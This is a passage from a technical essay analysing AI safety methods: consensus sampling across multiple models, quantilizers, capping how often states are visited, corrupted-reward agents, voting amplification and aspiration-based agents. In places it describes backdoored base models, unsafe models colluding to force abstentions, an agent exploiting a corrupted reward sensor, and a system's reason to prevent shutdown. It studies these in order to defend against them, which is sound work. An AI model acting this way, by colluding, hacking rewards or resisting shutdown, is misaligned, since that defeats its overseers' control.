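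*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, especially among instruction-tuned models. Switching architectures may not add enough diversity.

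These tests measured wrong answers to questions with a few options, whereas a program with a hidden security hole is one of an enormous number of possible programs, so models that share a misconception about the law would not necessarily write the same security hole. But the findings point to a conflict in the shared-base design. Keeping every model near one base raises their overlap, so the system abstains less, but it also gives them the base's faults. If the base has a backdoor, every model tuned from it may have the same one, and π0(U) is then large, which makes the bound R·M·π0(U) large too.

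### Using the leftover probability

Instead of abstaining, a system can ask a person to decide. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator does this with its leftover probability, as did the earlier imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Neither imitator rescales its probabilities, and the system always acts, but the human may have to make many of the decisions. In the A, B, C example with R = 1, the human would make 99% of them.

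*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It argues that abstaining is unacceptable for routine work such as medical diagnosis or programming. The algorithm runs the same R rounds but stores each rejected output with its acceptance probability. If every round fails, it keeps the s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities (or all R, if R < s). For each output it keeps, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave that output, and it returns the output with the highest total.

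The risk bound gains a second term:

q(U) ≤ R · μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U)

where μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models and ρ(U) is the probability that the fallback step returns an unsafe output. The proof assumes that unsafe models are a minority. It treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, which the same paper measured at about 72% in the setting that the proof covers. At that rate the fallback step makes most of the decisions, and nothing in the proof limits ρ(U).

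Suppose, as an extreme case, that two safe models spread their probability thinly over long texts and have no texts in common, while a third model always returns a harmful response E. Consensus sampling with s = 2 always abstains. In Reliable Consensus Sampling, every acceptance probability is zero, so all outputs tie in the ranking. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the two outputs it keeps include E about 56% of the time. It then chooses E, because the third model gives E probability 1. A simple mixture would return E only 33% of the time. The proof excludes this case by requiring Z to be above zero, and with even a little overlap the safe models' outputs would usually rank above E, but the bound doesn't show that they always would.

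The experiments used simulated models. The safe models had probability distributions built from the outputs of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and the unsafe models were perturbed versions of the safe ones. In the table, the share of responses from unsafe models is 100% minus the other two rates, which were published.

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
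|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

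The paper's main result is a higher "safe rate", the share of calls that end with a response from a safe model. Abstentions count against this rate, although they harm nobody. Reliable Consensus Sampling gave many more answers, and a larger share of its answers came from safe models, but it also returned more responses from unsafe models in every setting.

The safe rate also differs from what the consensus sampling theorem guarantees. The theorem limits the probability of an unsafe response relative to its probability under the safe models, regardless of which model drew it. An unsafe model can also draw a harmless response that the safe models would have written. So the poor results under collusion show that colluding models can make the system abstain, but they don't contradict the risk bound.

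The same paper proposes two variants. The first tosses a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or use the fallback. The second removes a model from future similar tasks if that model gave the highest probability to a response that later turned out to be unsafe. In simulation, the second variant identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. But it requires someone to discover that the response was unsafe, and no one may ever notice a hidden security hole or a secret message in a picture.

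## Mild optimization built from many bounded steps

Consensus sampling limits the risk of one response, but most useful work takes many decisions, each depending on the ones before. A system that runs a factory or a research project makes thousands. We examine what happens when such a system has a fixed budget for each decision.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes the aim as mild optimization. A mild optimizer should reach its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but no cleverer. Modest goals don't produce this behaviour by themselves, because a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might still use every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults.

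Taylor et al. also discuss satisficing, which means accepting any plan that clears a threshold. Suppose the system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which clears the threshold.

A quantilizer avoids this if such plans are rare under its base. According to Taylor et al., the main problem is finding the base. A random draw from it has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. Long tasks make this harder because the base almost never completes them by chance. A natural response is to quantilize each step, since a base for single steps is much easier to find.

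### Ten weeks of pump inspections

Suppose a maintenance system decides each week whether to inspect a pump or postpone the inspection. The base policy imitates the engineers, who postpone at random one week in ten. The proxy is the week's cost, so postponing always scores best. One missed inspection does no harm, but the pump bursts after ten in a row. Under the base policy, the chance that a ten-week plan postpones every inspection is one in 10 billion.

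The cheapest tenth of what the engineers do is to postpone, so a 0.1-quantilizer applied each week postpones every week, and the pump bursts. Each decision is within a ratio cap of 10, but the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the ratios multiply. Over ten steps, a sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be if the engineers were deciding.

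To keep the total factor at 10, each of ten steps must use q = 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79. With a hundred steps, q has to be about 0.98. The alternative is to quantilize once, over whole ten-week plans ranked by total cost.

| Rule | Average weeks postponed | Probability that the pump bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1-quantilizer each week | 10 | certain |
| Quantilizer each week, q = 0.79 | 1.26 | 1 in a billion |
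| One 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans | 2.8 | 1 in a billion |

The last two rules have the same cap on the whole plan, but the plan quantilizer adds about seven times as many postponed weeks. This follows from Taylor's optimality result if we treat a plan as a single action, because the weekly rule with q = 0.79 is then one of the policies that the plan quantilizer beats.

The same arithmetic shows why a chain of 99th-percentile actions isn't a 99th-percentile plan. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, each with a score that follows a bell curve under the base. An action at the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the average for its step, and a plan at the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the average for plans. A plan made entirely of 99th-percentile actions is 23 standard deviations above the average for plans, which the base would match less than once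 in 10¹¹⁹ attempts.

### When the factors don't compound

The factor of 10¹⁰ applies to whole sequences. Some kinds of harm grow much more slowly.

If each postponed inspection causes a fixed amount of wear, the expected wear adds up across weeks. The weekly 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes ten times the engineers' expected wear, whether it runs for ten weeks or a hundred. This assumes that one week's decision doesn't affect how much wear the next week's decision causes.

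Compounding also matters less if the catastrophe needs a final step that the base rarely takes in any situation. Real engineers would notice nine missed inspections. If they would then postpone again only once in a million times, the weekly quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. The whole sequence is still 10¹⁰ times likelier than under the base, but it is so unlikely under the base that the resulting risk is tolerable. More generally, if the base takes a disastrous action at most once in a million times in every situation, a hundred 0.1-quantilized steps take such an action with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

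"In every situation" is a strong requirement because the quantilized steps lead the system into situations the engineers rarely or never meet, where a model that imitates them has little data. For example, if nobody has ever missed nine inspections in a row, the model has to extrapolate what an engineer would do next.

According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the same kind of decision recurs. The pump shows two ways this can happen. Quantilizing each round separately can make a rare sequence certain, and quantilizing all the rounds together leaves little improvement in each.

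### Counting the choice in bits

One argument against quantilizers is that they are equivalent to an optimizer that can output only a few bits, an idea the field had already rejected. According to this argument, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores as well on any goal as a perfect optimizer whose plans are at most n bits long, give or take a constant number of bits.

The first half of the argument uses a pseudo-random generator to produce a long list of plans. About one plan in 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such plan probably appears within a few times 2ⁿ entries. Its position takes about n bits to write down, so an optimizer with that many bits can name a plan as good as the ones a quantilizer returns.

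In the other direction, there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ plans of n bits or less, so the best one makes up more than 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of them. If the base distribution gives short plans a reasonable share of its probability, a slightly stricter quantilizer does at least as well as the best short plan.

MIRI's researchers had mostly concluded that limiting an AI's output isn't enough to make it safe, so the argument was that the equivalence is a failure for quantilizers. But the two halves compare scores, not risk, and the protection in both methods comes from the base. If the plans on the list come from a safe base, the n-bit optimizer is also fairly safe, because it can only choose a catastrophe that appears on the list. With 1,000 plans on the list, an event with a base probability of one in a trillion has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. If the list contains every short computer program,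 there is no reason to expect the optimizer to be safe, and a quantilizer over the same programs would be no safer.

Bits are still convenient for accounting because they add across steps, while ratio caps multiply. At about 3.3 bits for each 0.1-quantilizer, ten steps use 33 bits, enough to pick out one person from everyone alive, and a hundred steps use 332. To stay within 3.3 bits over a hundred steps, a designer can allow an average of only 0.033 bits per step.

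### Capping how often each state occurs

A designer who accepts that harm adds up over time can replace a cap on whole plans with a weaker one and get more done. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completes a method for doing this in finite Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states and where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In Kosoy's version, each state has a known reward R and an unknown penalty P ≥ 0. The penalty could be anything, as long as its average under the base is at most 1, where the average is over time as well as chance and can give later steps less weight. The agent maximizes the worst case of R − ηP, where η sets how much the penalty matters. An adversary would put the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the base, as in Taylor's proof. So the agent maximizes

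E[R] − η·M, with M = the largest value of (agent's visits to s) / (base's visits to s) over all states s

Kosoy calls the best policy quantilal. Its expected penalty over the whole run is at most M times the base policy's, however long the run is. The agent can't always visit states in the proportions it wants, so a quantilal policy doesn't simply sample from the top fraction of states as an ordinary quantilizer does.

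As with the mixtures of control laws, a policy that looks only at the current state and the time can match the visits of one that remembers its history, so it has the same reward and the same M. If later rewards shrink by a constant factor per step, the policy doesn't need to know the time either. Kosoy showed first that a computer can find the policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, and then that it can find an exact one.

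The guarantee's coverage depends on which details the state includes. Suppose the maintenance system's state records only whether it inspected the pump this week. If the system postpones the inspection every week, it visits the "postponed" state ten times as often as the base policy does, so M is 10 even though the pump bursts.

If the state also records how many inspections the system has missed in a row, reaching "ten missed" with certainty would make M 10 billion, so the system has a strong reason to avoid it. It could still postpone every second week, which never leads to two missed inspections in a row. This policy reaches "one missed" five times in ten weeks, compared with 0.91 times for the base, so M is about 5.5. It postpones nearly twice as many inspections as the plan quantilizer, and the pump never bursts.

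But suppose the pump also fails after five missed inspections in total, and nobody knows this. The engineers miss five or more in about one in 600 ten-week plans, while the new policy misses exactly five every time. The designers can't detect this risk from M, because the state doesn't record the total. They have to include in the state everything the harm might depend on. If they include the whole history, the cap becomes a cap on whole histories, and the extra usefulness disappears.

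Kosoy's proofs do cover the whole sequence, under the assumption that the agent knows how its environment works.

### Choosing among states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) also quantilize over states in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, but their agent does it only once. The agent learns from an observed reward that is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most k of the n states have a wrong reward.

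The simple version of their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

If m states clear the threshold, the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most k/m. Otherwise it gets a true reward of at least δ. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that m is at least (1 − δ)·n. The average true reward is then at least

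δ · ( 1 − k / ((1 − δ)·n) )

This reaches its maximum of (1 − √(k/n))² when δ = 1 − √(k/n). If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the available reward in the long run.

We can read this as an ordinary quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over states. With 0.1% corrupt states, δ is about 0.97 and the ratio cap is about 32, so the agent ends up in a corrupt state at most about 3% of the time. The cap doesn't compound because the agent makes only one quantilized choice and then stays in the chosen state.

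Randomizing each action separately gives no such protection. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while an agent that chooses evenly between the two states spends only half its time there.

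Agents usually can't collect reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also give a general version. The agent assigns each high-reward policy its own set of states, with no overlap between sets, and every state in a set has to supply a fair share of that policy's reward. The agent then draws a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy that state was assigned to. A policy that depends on many states is therefore more likely to be chosen, and it would take many corrupt states to spoil it. Sampling directly from the high-reward policies wouldn't work, because a thousand of them might all collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

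Their theorem covers the general agent's whole behaviour, but the bound is often weak. An agent that has to travel between rewarding states spends little time in any of them, so only a low δ may be possible. The general agent also has to evaluate every policy first, and Everitt and colleagues call the definition unsuitable for practical use.

They tested the simple idea in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The good tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

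| Agent | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, but that value did badly with one good tile, where the assumption that high rewards are common fails. Still, choosing evenly between the good tile and the corrupt one would have averaged about 0.45, so the trained agent also fell well short of the definition.

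The guarantee concerns long-run reward, so it suits failures that only waste time, such as a robot staying in the shower, but not irreversible harm. The agent visits every state at least once before it chooses, and the theorem assumes that no state is a trap.

### Voting on each step

Paul Christiano's plan is to build a capable system from many calls to a weaker one, each of which handles a small part of a question. If one call makes the agent work against its overseers, the whole answer may be compromised. His reliability amplification reduces the chance that each call fails.

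The classic remedy is to compute each step three times and take the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. Christiano's scheme uses approval voting, which also works for questions with several acceptable answers, because copies can approve an answer they did not produce.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each a single call that fails 1% of the time. Without voting, at least one step almost certainly fails. Majority voting among three calls per step lowers the failure rate per step to about 0.03%, and the chance that any step fails to 26%. A second round of voting, which brings the total to nine calls per step, lowers the chance that any step fails to about 0.03%.

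These figures hold only if failures are rare on every input and independent between copies. If a particular question makes the agent fail 60% of the time, one round of voting raises that to 65%, and two rounds to 72%. One reply is that the scheme is meant only to prevent a change in the agent's motives, which shouldn't depend much on the question. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification. This answers the objection only if bad motives appear at random, but a backdoor would not activate at random.

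Voting limits the chance that each step fails, and adding up those chances gives a limit on the chance that the whole task fails. It does not limit how far the combined answer is from anything the base would produce. In the pump example, every copy would agree each week that postponing once is acceptable.

MIRI published a critique of Christiano's wider plan, along with his replies. Its main objection is that his answers deal with one difficulty at a time and may make others worse, and that nobody has described a concrete setup in which all the parts work at once. The objection isn't specific to voting, but the pump raises the same worry about steps that are each acceptable.

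### Passing a target from step to step

Quantilizers still rank plans by a proxy utility. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues want to avoid maximizing any such function, so they design agents that aim for a target, which they call an aspiration. In the simplest version, the target is a value for the expected total of some quantity, such as the number of apples an agent brings home.

The agent first computes the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action. In each state, it picks one action whose feasible target is at or below the current target and one whose feasible target is at or above it. It then randomizes between them so that the average equals the current target. After it observes the next state, it moves the target to the same relative position in that state's range.

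In their example, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time two times in three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose it aims for three apples on average and takes public transport. That choice can yield an average of two to four apples, so the target of three is halfway. If the agent reaches the market in time, its new target is halfway between three and six, or 4.5, so it tosses a coin to choose between one pack and two. If it arrives too late, it gets nothing, so the overall average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

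If the agent's model of the world is correct and the starting target is feasible, the expected total over the whole sequence provably equals the target. The proof works backwards from the last step and relies on the fact that linear rescaling preserves averages. Later versions use a range of acceptable values instead of a single target.

The theorem does not guarantee safety. The designers give the example of an agent told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial value, which could meet that target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They argue that many policies can meet a target, while usually only one or a few are optimal when maximizing, and that the agent can use this freedom to choose a safe policy. They propose separate criteria for this choice, such as avoiding large changes to the world or large gains in the agent's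 power.

The algorithm doesn't use a trusted base policy, so it has no ratio cap. A designer could add a cap by drawing the two candidate actions from a base policy. If the base puts half its probability on each side of the target, no action becomes more than twice as likely as under the base. This cap is one bit per step, so a sequence of ten actions could still become up to 1,024 times as likely.

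One objection is that a modest target can conflict with human interests as badly as an unlimited one. A system designed to make only a few trillion paperclips still has a reason to stop people from shutting it down. The designers reply that the system should refuse such tasks, and that for the most powerful systems a human jury might have to approve each plan. They agree that targets alone don't make a system safe.

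They also give two reasons for not quantilizing over whole policies. Searching through a large share of all policies is infeasible, and unsafe policies might not be rare among the successful ones. The first reason is weaker than it looks for mild quantilizers, because a 0.1-quantilizer needs only about ten draws from the base, plus a way to predict how well each would do. Sampling becomes infeasible only when the ratio cap is too large to be useful. The Lego-stacking agent described earlier illustrates the second reason, which applies to any method that selects hard for success.

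### What a small budget per step costs

Keeping the total factor at 10 allows little improvement in a long task. In the 100-step plan with bell-curve scores, a 0.1-quantilizer at each step improves the average step by 1.75 standard deviations, but the total factor for the whole plan is capped only at 10¹⁰⁰. Quantilizing once over whole plans improves the average step by 0.18 standard deviations. Using q = 0.98 at every step improves it by 0.055, which few users would notice.

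The designer can divide the budget unevenly. If one decision matters far more than the others, the system can use a 0.1-quantilizer there and copy the base everywhere else, and the cap is still 10. When all the steps matter equally, spreading the budget evenly is better.

Some tasks need more optimization than any of these arrangements can provide. If the base succeeds at a task with probability s, a policy with a ratio cap of M succeeds with probability at most M·s. To succeed half the time at something the base achieves once in a billion attempts, the cap has to be at least 500 million, or about 29 bits. Dividing the work into a hundred steps doesn't lower the total cap required. Each step could use q = 0.82, which looks very mild, but the per-step caps of 1/q would still multiply to about 500 million.

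Curing cancer is probably a task of this kind. Moderate actions might still bring some other benefit after the chain has left the base's usual behaviour, but nobody has stated what that benefit is or proved that it exists.

A designer can also narrow the guarantee. MIRI describes Taylor's idea of targeted-impact quantilization, where the system has a low impact within a specified domain but not overall. Kosoy's method narrows the guarantee to harms that depend on the states visited. Both require designers to know in advance what kind of harm to guard against, whereas ordinary quantilizers are appealing because they don't.

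The other option is to start from a better base policy. If the base policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a billion, the necessary cap falls from 500 million to 500. A capable model that imitates careful experts might achieve this, but its rate of rare catastrophes would have to be low enough to remain acceptable when multiplied by 500. Estimating a rate that low takes far more testing than estimating how often the model succeeds.
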